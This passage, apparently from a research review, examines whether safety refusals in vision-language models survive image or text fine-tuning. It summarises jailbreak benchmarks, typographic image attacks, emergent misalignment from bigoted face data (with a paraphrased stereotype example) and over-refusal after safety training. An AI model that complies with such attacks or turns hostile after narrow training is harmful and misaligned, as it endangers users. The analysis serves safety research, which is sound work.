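Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* by trying to reverse the habit without teaching the model anything about danger. They took 2,000 harmless medical examples with images and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples and trained several models with LoRA. Refusals made up 28.57% of the examples, all in response to harmless questions.

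The success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B in MM-SafetyBench, which uses harmful requests with images, fell from 96.37% to 5.60%. If the model had merely learned to refuse 28.57% of the time, about 70% of these attacks would still have worked. The model still answered 90.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, so it could apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well enough that most of its new refusals were of harmful requests. But it also refused more ordinary image questions in one collection, where its answer rate fell from 100% to 88.4%.

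The repair was much weaker for typed requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 82.0% of XSTest's harmful requests after the training, up from 75.5%. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B refused 90.5% of them before any image training. Their score for LLaVA was close to that of Wang, Guan and colleagues, so the comparison is reasonable. It suggests that the artificial refusals reversed less than half of the drop in the refusal rate.

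Another version of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang, Guan and colleagues made artificial refusals 2% or 5% of the original visual instruction tuning data. The MM-SafetyBench success rate dropped to about 60%, but refusals of harmful typed requests were 77.0% and 73.0%, hardly different from 75.5%. The artificial refusals seem to have mainly corrected a tendency to answer anything that comes with a picture. This doesn't rule out a separate tendency for typed requests, since all the artificial refusals were answers to questions about images. Using artificial refusals to answer harmless typed questions would test this more directly.

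There is some evidence for such a habit in the XSTest scores that Zong and colleagues reported. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 17.0 percentage points more of the harmful requests than Vicuna, and 17.2 points more of the harmless ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates a general readiness to say yes from an ability to tell two kinds of case apart. It measures the ability as

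$$d' = z(\text{share of harmless requests answered}) - z(\text{share of harmful requests answered}),$$

where z converts a share into its position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 84% becomes about 1. If training only makes a model readier to answer, both terms rise by the same amount and d′ stays where it was.

Vicuna-7B has a d′ of 1.95, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has a d′ of 1.98. For the 13B pair, the values are 2.28 and 2.33. On this measure, full fine-tuning left the models about as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and changed only how often they answered. The d′ for MiniGPT-v2 fell slightly, from 2.36 to 2.19, and the d′ for the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to 1.67. With only a few hundred requests, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 may be due to chance.

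A general habit of complying does not explain every result. The adapted Vicuna of Lee, Kim and colleagues refused 25.3% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 27.3% before adaptation, yet its attack success rate on harmful requests rose fivefold. A general willingness to answer would have noticeably reduced refusals of harmless requests too. The harmful requests came from different collections and many were disguised, so image training might have hurt the model's ability to see through disguises. For the adapted Llama-2, however, refusals of harmless requests fell from 68.0% to 19.6% as the attack success rate rose, which is what a habit of complying would produce.

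### Plain forgetting

Neural networks often lose an ability when trained on something else, because the new training changes weights that the ability depended on. Pantazopoulos and colleagues thought this was the more plausible explanation for their results, but they did not test it.

If image training weakens refusals by causing general forgetting, it should damage other text abilities too, but the evidence for such damage is mixed. On MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, Zong and colleagues measured a drop from 48.55% for Vicuna-7B to 36.52% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But MiniGPT-v2, which had the largest increase on AdvBench, scored only about 4 points lower on MMLU than Llama-2-Chat. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested their Llama-2 models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages. The average score was 51.4% both before and after image training, while the attack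 success rate rose by 44 percentage points, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain their models' weaker refusals.

Forgetting could still be selective. Image data is full of questions and answers, so it continually trains reading, reasoning and writing, but it contains almost no refusals. Forgetting is therefore difficult to separate from a habit of complying, since both follow from that lack of refusals. The two explanations differ in whether the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The XSTest scores suggest that it mostly can when requests are plain.

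Lee, Kim and colleagues also looked for where in the backbone the loss occurs. They froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier work on text models had identified as important for refusals, and repeated the training. The attack success rate on typed requests was 41.3%, compared with 58.6% in the unfrozen run they used for this comparison. Freezing the layers below or above did not help. Changes in the middle layers therefore seem to account for some of the damage, but 41.3% is still about four times the original model's rate, and most of the loss occurred even with those layers frozen.

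Training on text alone produces the same kind of damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school mathematics problems, on judging whether film reviews are positive, or on computer code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after the same kind of mathematics training. Image training weakens refusals of text requests, but there's little reason to think the images are the cause. Fine-tuning on an insurer's photographs of damaged cars carries at least as much risk as fine-tuning on the insurer's written claims.

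### Repairing text refusals with image examples

Zong and colleagues built a safety dataset, VLGuard, that can be used to test the opposite possibility, that teaching a model to refuse requests with images also makes it refuse more text-only requests. Its training set has 977 harmful images, each paired with an instruction the model should refuse, and 1,023 harmless images, each paired with one harmless and one unacceptable instruction. GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions and answers.

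They fine-tuned the already trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard plus 5,000 of its original training examples, which took less than an hour on two processors. Afterwards it answered none of the plain AdvBench requests, 13.08% of those with the added instruction to agree, and 6.0% of XSTest's harmful requests. All three rates were lower than Vicuna's before image training. Adding VLGuard to the original training instead worked about as well. This is fairly strong evidence of cross-modal transfer, because the refusals added to the training data were all answers to requests with images.

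When Wang, Guan and colleagues replaced VLGuard's training images with random harmless ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused 93.0% of harmful typed requests, compared with 96.5% with the original images. The model evidently learned to refuse mostly from the dangerous wording and the refusals in the training data. This experiment comes close to the control that studies of harmful image training need, though it replaces the images instead of removing them.

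Text-only safety data transferred less well to images. After Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on such data, the model also answered none of the AdvBench requests, but it still answered 56.57% of VLGuard's requests with harmful images (down from 72.62%) and 87.0% of requests written inside an image (down from 90.4%).

Mixing VLGuard into image training worked less well for Lee, Kim and colleagues than for Zong and colleagues. The success rate of attacks with images fell to 3.1%, but the rate for typed requests fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. It remained much higher on WildJailbreak (48.6%) than on SorryBench (15.8%). AdvBench's direct instructions are easier to refuse, so a rate near zero on AdvBench may not mean that text refusals have recovered.

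Training on VLGuard after the image training, instead of during it, brought their rate for typed requests down to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless requests. Similarly, when Zong and colleagues left out the 5,000 ordinary examples, LLaVA answered only 41.6% of the harmless requests, down from 91.2%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a more recent and more severe case, in which Rong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard and its refusals of harmless requests in a test called MOSSBench rose from 21.0% to 95.0%. A model that refuses nearly everything will also pass a test of harmful requests, so evidence of repair must include results for both harmful and harmless requests.

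### Evidence that text refusals survive

Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between Qwen-VL-Chat and its backbone when they asked about harmful content in captions. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute the problem to the images, which push the model's activations away from those that text produces, rather than to lasting damage to the backbone. On this view, a vision-language model should be nearly as safe as its backbone when it receives only text.

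The disagreement probably comes more from the tests than from the models. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also included Qwen-VL-Chat among their three models, and found that it gave more harmful answers than its backbone. They asked for help with prohibited activities, often with a jailbreak prompt, and always attached a picture. Xu and colleagues asked for a description of toxic content in a caption, without a picture or a jailbreak prompt. A model could easily avoid toxic descriptions as reliably as before while complying more often with requests for instructions.

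The effect also depends on how secure a refusal was before training. Moderate damage may leave a secure refusal in place, as in the one-layer example with a cosine of 0.5. LLaVA's responses to plain AdvBench requests changed little, but its responses to harder requests changed a great deal. "Text refusals survived" and "text refusals weakened" can therefore both be accurate for the same model, depending on the requests tested.

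### Newer models

Most of these measurements come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, and results from later models are harder to interpret. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the largest effect in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They fine-tuned only the backbone of Qwen2-VL-7B on OmniAlign-V, a set of 205,000 image-question-answer examples meant to bring models closer to human preferences. The model failed to refuse 2 of 520 AdvBench requests (0.38%) before the training and 236 (45.38%) afterwards.

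The paper does not state whether those requests came with an image, so the result may belong in the grid's right-hand column instead of its left. The score also counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure. OmniAlign-V trains models to give long, detailed answers, and some of those may have been counted as failures even though they steered the user away from harm. Even if many were, the increase is so large that a dataset's benign purpose is probably not enough to make image fine-tuning safe for current models.

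Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the insurer's in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*. They took models that had already been safety-trained on images and fine-tuned them on six image tasks in turn, including classification, science questions and reading text in photographs. Safety kept declining as they trained the models on more tasks. They measured safety with image-based benchmarks, including VLGuard, so their experiments show damage on image inputs but don't show whether the models also became less likely to refuse typed requests.

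Lee, Kim and colleagues found high attack success rates on typed requests for three other open models: 55.8% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, 56.1% for MiniCPM-V-2.6 and 85.5% for Phi-3-Vision. These scores are less useful for judging the effect of image training because the team did not test the language models these were built on, which may have been nearly as unsafe beforehand.

Recent models seem to have overcome the loss of general text ability. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 71.9% for the text-only Qwen3 of the same size. This doesn't show that their refusals are intact, since the adapted Llama-2 also kept its general abilities but lost most of its resistance to harmful requests.

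Models trained on images from the start have no earlier text-only version to serve as a baseline. For these models, the useful comparison is between the released model's refusals of text-only requests before and after fine-tuning on ordinary images.

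## Does harmful image training spread to text-only conversations?

The effects of harmful image training can spread to text-only conversations, at least when the training changes the model enough. In February 2026, Gulati and Raval reported that a small vision-language model fine-tuned on bigoted answers about photographs of faces also gave bad answers to typed questions on unrelated subjects. Its answers to questions with pictures were worse. This is the most direct evidence available, but it comes from a single model and doesn't cover refusals.

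### Training on prejudice about faces

Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B, an open Google model with about four billion parameters, on 1,500 examples from a dataset of about 1,800. Each example pairs a photograph of a face with a leading question and a bigoted answer. One question is whether a man is likely to be involved in drug smuggling, given his style and ethnicity. The harmful answer is that he works for a cartel and that men like him grow up around violence. Other answers insult people for their race, age or sex.

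The researchers trained versions of the model with LoRA ranks from 8 to 256 and tested them on 150 text prompts and 250 questions about pictures, all unrelated to the training subject. The table gives the judged misalignment scores out of 100, based on the worst of three answers.

| LoRA rank | Typed prompts | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.19 | 39.12 |
| 128 | 41.19 | 70.71 |

At rank 8, the answers to typed prompts contained almost nothing harmful. Their 150 scores total about 180, which two very harmful answers could account for. At rank 128, harmful answers to typed prompts must have been common. Scores on both tests rose with rank and levelled off at the higher ranks.

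Training on data in which only 10% of the examples were harmful did substantial damage, with a reported score of 39.12 ± 1.51. The paper gives the same score and margin for rank 8, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. If the 10% result is right, an insurer could damage its model by training it on claim records in which one note in ten insults the customer in the photograph.

### Across subjects before across modalities

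Narrow training also has broad effects in text-only models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn only the narrow harmful task, but a general solution is more stable and more efficient. For Gemma, the narrow task would be insulting people in photographs, and the general solution would be giving hostile answers to everything.

At rank 8, Gemma's harmful behaviour seems to have spread from faces to other kinds of image but hardly at all to text-only prompts. So it transferred more easily to new subjects than to a new modality, unless the original Gemma already scored badly on the image questions.

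The separate-regions view predicts the rank 8 result. Liu, Shang and colleagues argue in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that images shift a model's activations away from those of text. If so, training that mostly changes how the model responds to the shifted activations could leave its answers to text-only prompts nearly unchanged.

The rank 128 result is harder to explain on that view. None of the harmful examples was text-only, yet the score on text prompts reached 41.19. Chakraborty and colleagues expect a change to the backbone to affect the model's answers whatever the input, and at rank 128 it did. Between ranks 8 and 128, the text score rose by 40.0 points and the image score by 31.6, so the gap narrowed as higher ranks allowed fine-tuning to change the model more.

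Partial sharing would explain both results. In the one-layer example with a cosine of 0.5, weaker training changed behaviour only in the trained modality, while stronger training changed it in both. Gemma's text score follows the same pattern. A transfer ratio would measure this more exactly, but it requires the original model's score on each test, and the rise from rank 8 to rank 128 is not a substitute.

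Testing the third view, that the developer's design decides how much transfers, requires comparing at least two designs. Gulati and Raval chose Gemma3-4B because of limited computing power. They saw similar patterns after training it on different narrow datasets, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of the face data, but this doesn't show whether larger models or models with a different connector would behave the same way.

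### Why the gap may be misleading

The two tests used different questions, so the difference between 70.71 and 41.19 doesn't cleanly measure how much less the training affects text-only conversations. Some subjects may draw more hostile answers than others. A fairer test would give the model the same 150 prompts with and without an unrelated picture, both before and after training.

Gemma may also have learned to be hostile mainly when it receives an image, because every harmful example included one. In text-only models too, emergent misalignment is stronger on inputs that resemble the training data. This could produce the gap even if the backbone otherwise handles images and text in much the same way. Running the 150 prompts with a blank picture would test this as well. If the scores jumped towards 70, this association would explain most of the gap.

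The judge's instructions also list misrepresenting the picture as a possible sign of misalignment, so it could penalise answers about pictures for a reason that doesn't apply to text-only prompts. In one example, the rank 128 model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the image, and the judge gave it 95. Some of the 70.71 may therefore come from the model having become worse at interpreting images. The judge must also choose the higher score when in doubt, which would inflate both results.

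Keeping only the worst of three answers inflates the scores further. Suppose every answer scores either 0 (harmless) or 90 (appalling), and each prompt has the same chance of an appalling answer. A score of 41.19 would then require only about 18% of individual answers to be appalling, because 46% of prompts would draw at least one in three attempts. When Gulati and Raval averaged all three answers instead, in an appendix, the rank 128 score on image questions fell from 70.71 to 55.23, but image questions still scored worse than text questions at every rank, and both scores still rose with rank.

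A more serious uncertainty is which parts of Gemma the training changed. The paper says that the image encoder was frozen but also that the LoRA matrices covered vision layers. Typed prompts bypass the encoder, so if training changed it, some of the damage on images could not have reached them. A gap between image and text results would then appear even if the backbone treated images and text identically. If the encoder was frozen, the gap has to come from the backbone, the connector or the test itself.

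The paper's analysis of internal activations hints that the encoder changed. Gulati and Raval looked for the few directions that capture most of the misalignment, and found 10 to 15 in the language layers and fewer than five in layers 18 and 25 of the encoder. A frozen encoder produces the same activations for a picture before and after fine-tuning. If the analysis compared the fine-tuned model with the original, as their later steering experiment did, there would have been no difference to analyse in a frozen encoder.

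### Hostile answers and lost refusals

The tests contained no harmful requests, so they don't show whether Gemma would comply with one. It might answer typed prompts with contempt but still refuse to explain how to make a poison. Researchers studying emergent misalignment in text-only models distinguish it from a loss of refusals. The judge's scale mixes the two, since it covers bias and an aggressive tone as well as compliance with harmful requests.

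No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on harmful image examples and then counted its refusals of dangerous typed requests. The closest evidence comes from safety training. When Zong and colleagues taught LLaVA to refuse requests with images, it also refused more typed requests. Image examples can therefore change text refusals, and harmful ones could probably weaken them. Harmful training also spreads between languages, which supports this inference.

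How much refusals would weaken is harder to guess. The bigoted answers teach Gemma to go along with a prejudiced question, which is a kind of compliance, but they contain no instructions for anything dangerous. A dataset of photographs with step-by-step criminal advice would train against refusals more directly. Compared with the face data, it might weaken refusals of typed requests more but make the model less rude.

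### Partial repair with harmless images

Gulati and Raval also tried to undo the damage by training the rank 128 model further on about 2,000 examples from BeaverTails-V, a dataset of image questions and answers with safety labels. They used only examples labelled safe, and chose a narrow subject unrelated to the faces because a developer repairing a model may not know what the harmful data contained. The score on image questions fell from 70.71 to 40.79.

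Text-only models have been easier to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred harmless examples efficiently restored good behaviour. Gemma received several times as many and still scored about 40, and one of its answers to an ordinary image question after the repair was still judgmental and full of stereotypes. However, the studies used different models and measures. A full repair would return Gemma to its original score on the same image questions.

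The data labeled "safe" could include careful answers to sensitive questions as well as plain descriptions of pictures. Training on careful answers would be a form of safety training, so harmless data in general might explain less of the improvement than the researchers suggest. Both repair scores also come from image questions, so they don't show whether repairing the model with pictures improved its text-only answers.

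Changing the activations directly worked less well. The researchers averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at one layer to get a vector c. They then replaced each activation h with h − αc while the model wrote its answer, where α sets the strength of the correction. At layer 20, the best setting (α = 1.7) reduced the score to 50.36. The same strength at layer 25 left it at 69.09, probably because such a large correction made the answers less coherent. Adding the vector at layer 20 instead of subtracting it raised the score to 79.17, so the vector captured part of the harmful change. But this method needs a copy of the original model, and a developer who has one could go back to using it.

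### The picture or the answer

The face dataset combines harmless pictures with harmful text. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, training models on menacing pictures with harmless text, and found that attacks on the models succeeded less often afterwards. This suggests that disturbing images need not make a model less safe.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to turn abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of threatening scenes, with details such as dark lighting, warning signs and surveillance cameras. An image generator produced 700 pictures from these descriptions. GPT-4o-mini also answered six neutral questions about each picture, such as "What elements are present in the image?", which gave 4,200 examples, none containing a refusal. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the backbone with LoRA at rank 128.

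They then averaged the attack success rate over three collections of harmful requests with images. One of these, FigStep, uses typographic images.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.77% | 14.18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.12% | 15.88% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.52% | 18.68% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.71% | 23.76% |

They also tested Gemma 3 4B, the model that became much more hostile in Gulati and Raval's study after training on ordinary faces with bigoted answers. When they trained it on only 60 of the threatening pictures with neutral answers, its attack success rate on FigStep fell from 37.0% to 7.2%. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast fits the idea that the model learns how to behave mainly from the answers.

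Yang and colleagues instead think that repeated exposure to threatening scenes makes a model more vigilant, much as narrow harmful training gives it a toxic character. As support, they identified a feature in Qwen2.5-VL's backbone that is linked to words such as "warning", "danger" and "refuse" and became more active after the training. Strengthening this feature in the original model lowered the attack success rate by 18 percentage points, and removing it from the trained model raised the rate by 14.

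The experiments don't establish that the pictures were responsible, because they include no run on harmless pictures with the same kinds of question. Training on descriptions of gardens might have had a similar effect. The model spent five passes through the data learning to describe images, so when it later received a picture of a written request, it may have described the picture instead of carrying out the request. The results fit this possibility. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate fell by 83% on FigStep and 63% on MM-SafetyBench, but only 50% on SPA-VL, which relies less on writing inside the picture.

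The paper reports that the trained models often explained the risk and suggested a safer alternative, and that the judge rated their responses as much more constructive than before. If that is accurate, a habit of describing images can't fully explain the improvement. Training on harmless images also made several other models less safe, so such training doesn't automatically improve safety. But only a run with harmless images would show how much the threatening content matters.

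The text may also have been less neutral than the researchers intended. GPT-4o-mini wrote its answers from the description used to generate each picture, and those descriptions included words such as "ominous" and "menacing". One of the standard questions was what impression the place gives, which is hard to answer neutrally about a menacing control room. The researchers filtered the examples for neutral wording, but they used an overall score that also included clarity and consistency, so some loaded answers could have passed.

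Two of their other tests have the same weakness. In the first, the FigStep rate for Qwen2.5-VL fell only to 22.8% when GPT-5 prepared the data, compared with 12.0% when GPT-4o-mini did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to vaguer pictures, but each model wrote the answers as well as the picture descriptions, so the answers could also explain the difference. In the second test, 12 visual styles from photorealistic to abstract all gave rates between 11.2% and 13.7%. The researchers conclude that the subject of a picture matters more than its style, but the rates would also be similar if the pictures hardly mattered.

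Yang and colleagues also say that safety learned in one modality does not transfer to another. Their evidence is that safety training on images protected models against image attacks better than text-only safety training did. They argue that text training leaves the visual pathway unchanged, but their image training also froze the encoder, so both kinds of training acted through the backbone. The two datasets also differed in content, which could explain the result even if safety does transfer between modalities.

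All of their safety tests used images, so it is unclear whether the training also made models more careful in text-only conversations. There is some reason to expect that it did, because the feature they found lies in the shared backbone. If the models learned only to describe pictures, they should refuse typed requests about as often as before. Testing them on AdvBench's typed requests before and after the training would help distinguish the two explanations.

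Research on teaching models to refuse also suggests that they learn mainly from the text. *Safety Mirage* found that safety fine-tuning of vision-language models ties refusals to superficial patterns in the wording. Wang, Guan and colleagues got nearly the same refusals of typed requests after replacing harmful training images with random harmless ones. Neither result concerns harmful fine-tuning, but there's no obvious reason why a model would learn to misbehave mainly from the images if it learns to refuse mainly from the text.

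Gulati and Raval's dataset includes a safe answer to every question, so training a model on the same photographs and questions with the safe answers would show how much of the damage comes from the bigoted ones. Training on the bigoted answers without the photographs would show what the photographs add. Because every example includes a face, Gemma could learn to be hostile only when given a picture. Removing the photographs would remove that cue and might increase the damage to text-only conversations.

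## Does text-only fine-tuning change safety on images?

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a vision-language model on harmful text alone and then measured how often it refused harmful images. Gulati and Raval tested Gemma with and without pictures, but every example they trained it on included a photograph. The best evidence comes from studies that do the reverse, training a model on text to remove harmful behaviour and then attacking it with images. This training usually makes the model safer against image attacks too, at least when the harmful content is in the words. Fine-tuning on harmful text would therefore probably weaken refusals of harmful images.

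### The missing experiment

A direct test would require few resources. A researcher could take Gulati and Raval's 1,500 examples, replace each photograph with a written description of the person, fine-tune Gemma on this text-only version with the same settings, and ask it the same 250 questions about pictures. The original Gemma scored only 1.37 out of 100 for misalignment on those questions, so its score could rise by more than 98 points. A second run on openly dangerous instructions, like those Qi and colleagues used on text-only models, would show how the training affects refusals.

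Researchers could apply harmful fine-tuning to a language model before turning it into a vision-language model. That would answer a different question, because visual instruction tuning would change the model's refusals again. *SafeBench* (2024) reports that three language models with similar safety (InternLM2-20B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B) became multimodal models with very different safety, and that good multimodal training can make up for a weak backbone.

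### Little left to break

The choice of model matters because many older models seldom refused harmful images even before harmful fine-tuning. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs 2,241 images with harmless-sounding questions that become dangerous only in combination with the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused none of them and gave a safety warning in 6.6% of its answers. Harmful text training could therefore raise its attack success rate on this test by at most 6.6 percentage points, even if it removed all caution from the backbone. Because of this floor problem, already seen with Qwen-VL-Chat's gun pictures, a small change after training is not evidence that image safety is separate from text safety.

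Refusal rates for harmful text prompts can also be very low. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports that LLaVA and VILA models refused harmful prompts less often in a multimodal format than as plain text, but on most of its datasets they were already poor at refusing the plain-text versions.

Some newer models would be much better subjects. When Li and colleagues put harmful requests inside images and added a neutral typed instruction, each of the ten models they tested refused between 61% and 100% of the requests. Refusal rates also depend on the wording of the typed question. When the question was harmless but the image was harmful, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time, though many of their answers may have been acceptable. MiMo-VL would suit a test of harmful text with a harmless image, since Zhang and colleagues found that it refused 93.9% of harmful typed requests alone and 67.9%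 with a blank image attached.

Even with an older model, a researcher could look only at the image requests it refused before fine-tuning. If it refused 100 of 500 requests and then answered 60 of those 100 after fine-tuning, it would have lost 60% of its image refusals, although its overall attack success rate would have risen by only 12 points. The researcher would also need to run the original model twice, because models often choose their words partly at random, so some requests refused on the first run would succeed on the second without any fine-tuning.

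### Removing harm with text alone

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a harmful behaviour or piece of knowledge. The two main studies of whether it transfers between text and images use the same formula, which combines three aims:

$$L = -0.5\,\mathrm{CE}(x_h, y_h) + \mathrm{CE}(x_h, y_r) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}};\ x_n)$$

The cross-entropy, CE, is large when the model assigns an answer low probability. Training lowers L, so the first term, which has a minus sign, makes the harmful answer y_h to a harmful request x_h less probable. The second term makes a refusal, y_r, more probable. The third term penalises the model for answering ordinary inputs, x_n, differently from the original model, which should protect the trained model's general abilities.

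In the published version of their paper, *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They trained LoRA matrices in the language model and kept the vision encoder and connector frozen. For text unlearning, they took harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary ones from TruthfulQA, both text datasets. They then attacked the models with two sets of image-and-text requests, Jailbreak in Pieces and a small version of JailBreakV.

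The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama-Guard classified as unsafe. It also includes two versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on FigStep's typographic images, one by unlearning and one by ordinary refusal training.

| Model and training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, text unlearning | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
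| LLaVA-1.5, image unlearning | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, image refusal training | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, original | 12.2 | 54.9 | 40.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6, text unlearning | 5.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Text unlearning cut the success rate of both kinds of image attack by at least 90% in both models. Phrase matching gave similar results, and LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces fell from 91.0% to 8.0%. This is strong evidence that training on text alone can change how a model answers requests with images.

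The result is weaker evidence for Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that text is better than images for safety training. The image data came from FigStep, which is small and contains only typographic images, while the text data covered many kinds of harm. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that poor coverage may explain why image unlearning did worse.

Their unlearned LLaVA-1.5 kept its accuracy on ordinary image questions (68.5%, compared with 68.2% before). But when Hu and colleagues tried textual unlearning on the same model, its output became repetitive and it scored zero on two general tests, MME and MM-Vet. It still scored above 90% for safety on every image benchmark in their main comparison, so a model can get a high safety score even when it is broken.

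*SGM* (2025) adjusted LLaVA-1.5-7B's neurons using only text and tested the model on 313 requests from MM-SafetyBench. The harmful rate was 0.06, the same as with the paper's own method, which used images and text. But with text alone, 161 of the answers had fewer than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3 under the paper's method. Some of the apparent transfer from text to images may therefore come from cutting answers short.

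### When the question gives the picture away

Many image benchmarks can't show whether safety has transferred to images, because the typed question already reveals the danger. Hu and colleagues used a safety classifier to judge the requests in four benchmarks, both with the images and from the text alone. In each benchmark, less than 1% of requests were judged harmful with the image but not from the text alone. A model could refuse nearly all the harmful requests without looking at the image, so these benchmarks would be just as poor a test of whether harmful fine-tuning transfers to images.

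JailBreakV was one of the four, so text unlearning may have succeeded there just by improving text refusals. Jailbreak in Pieces puts more of the harmful content in the image, but some of its typed requests are also alarming, such as one that asks how to plant the pictured objects on a plane and escape undetected. The unlearned LLaVA identified the objects as drug pipes and gave that as its reason for refusing, so it used the image in at least one case.

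Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to remove this leak, then compared safety training on text alone with safety training on images and text. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged to be refusals or to include a warning.

| Model | Original | Text training | Image-and-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

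They emphasise that text training fell short of image-and-text training in every model. That emphasis is fair for the two LLaVA models, where the gain from text training was only half as large in the smaller model and less than a third as large in the larger one. On one of the leaky benchmarks, however, text training had raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety rate from 50.6% to 96.4%.

Text-only training raised Qwen2-VL's score on VLSBench by 54 points, 83% of the gain from training with images, even though the test is designed so that the typed words don't reveal that a request is unsafe. Most of the improvement came from warnings rather than refusals. Because every request in VLSBench is meant to be unsafe, a model that had learned to attach warnings to everything would also score well. Some of the model's general abilities also declined, as its MM-Vet score fell from 53.8 to 46.5. Still, this result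 is the best sign that text training can affect a newer model's responses to dangerous pictures.

The low LLaVA scores could also have a cause unrelated to modality. VLSBench's dangers are subtle, and training on openly harmful text may not teach a model to spot subtle dangers in any form. When Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures with captions for 200 requests, Qwen2-VL's safety rate rose only from 16.0% to 22.5%, and InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%, so both models still failed on most requests when the pictures were described in words. Testing the text-trained LLaVA on captions would show how much of its failure came from the pictures.

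### Unlearning in both directions

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer from text to images and from images to text in three models with different connectors. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a small projection network, IDEFICS-9B uses added attention layers with gates, and InstructBLIP-7B uses a component called a Q-Former, which compresses each image into 32 vectors.

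In the main comparison, only the backbone was trained, using LoRA at rank 32 for 1,000 steps. Text unlearning used 1,500 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and was tested on images with FigStep. Image unlearning used 1,500 JailBreakV examples and was tested with 72 typed requests covering 12 dangerous subjects. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Model and judge | Images, before | Images, after text unlearning | Typed, before | Typed, after image unlearning |
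|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, Llama-Guard | 33.8 | 0.4 | 36.1 | 13.9 |
| LLaVA, phrase matching | 85.6 | 0.9 | 73.6 | 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP, Llama-Guard | 12.4 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| InstructBLIP, phrase matching | 96.6 | 4.4 | 95.2 | 3.1 |
| IDEFICS, Llama-Guard | 0.3 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 9.7 |
| IDEFICS, phrase matching | 92.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 31.9 |

Text unlearning nearly eliminated successful FigStep attacks on LLaVA by either measure. The IDEFICS result is less impressive. Although the model almost never refused before unlearning, Llama-Guard classified only 0.3% of its answers as unsafe, so there were hardly any harmful answers to remove.

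FigStep also tests a narrow kind of transfer, because its requests appear as writing in the image. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that all 500 images come with the same harmless typed text. The model must therefore get the request from the image, but the request is still in words. LLaVA's 0.4% doesn't show how the model would respond to a photograph of a half-finished forgery.

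Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers better from text to images than from images to text. The gap in LLaVA is large (0.4% versus 13.9%), but the two tests differ too much to establish its cause. FigStep uses one format throughout, while the typed set includes direct questions, fiction and academic framing. Some typed questions, such as one about controlled demolition in mining, have legitimate answers, so a safe model might not refuse them all. A fairer comparison would give both unlearned models the same requests, once as text and once as images.

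The typed set is also small. LLaVA's 13.9% is 10 answers out of 72, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 24%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the set contains six versions of a request on each subject and a model's answers to those six are probably related.

### Does the connector decide?

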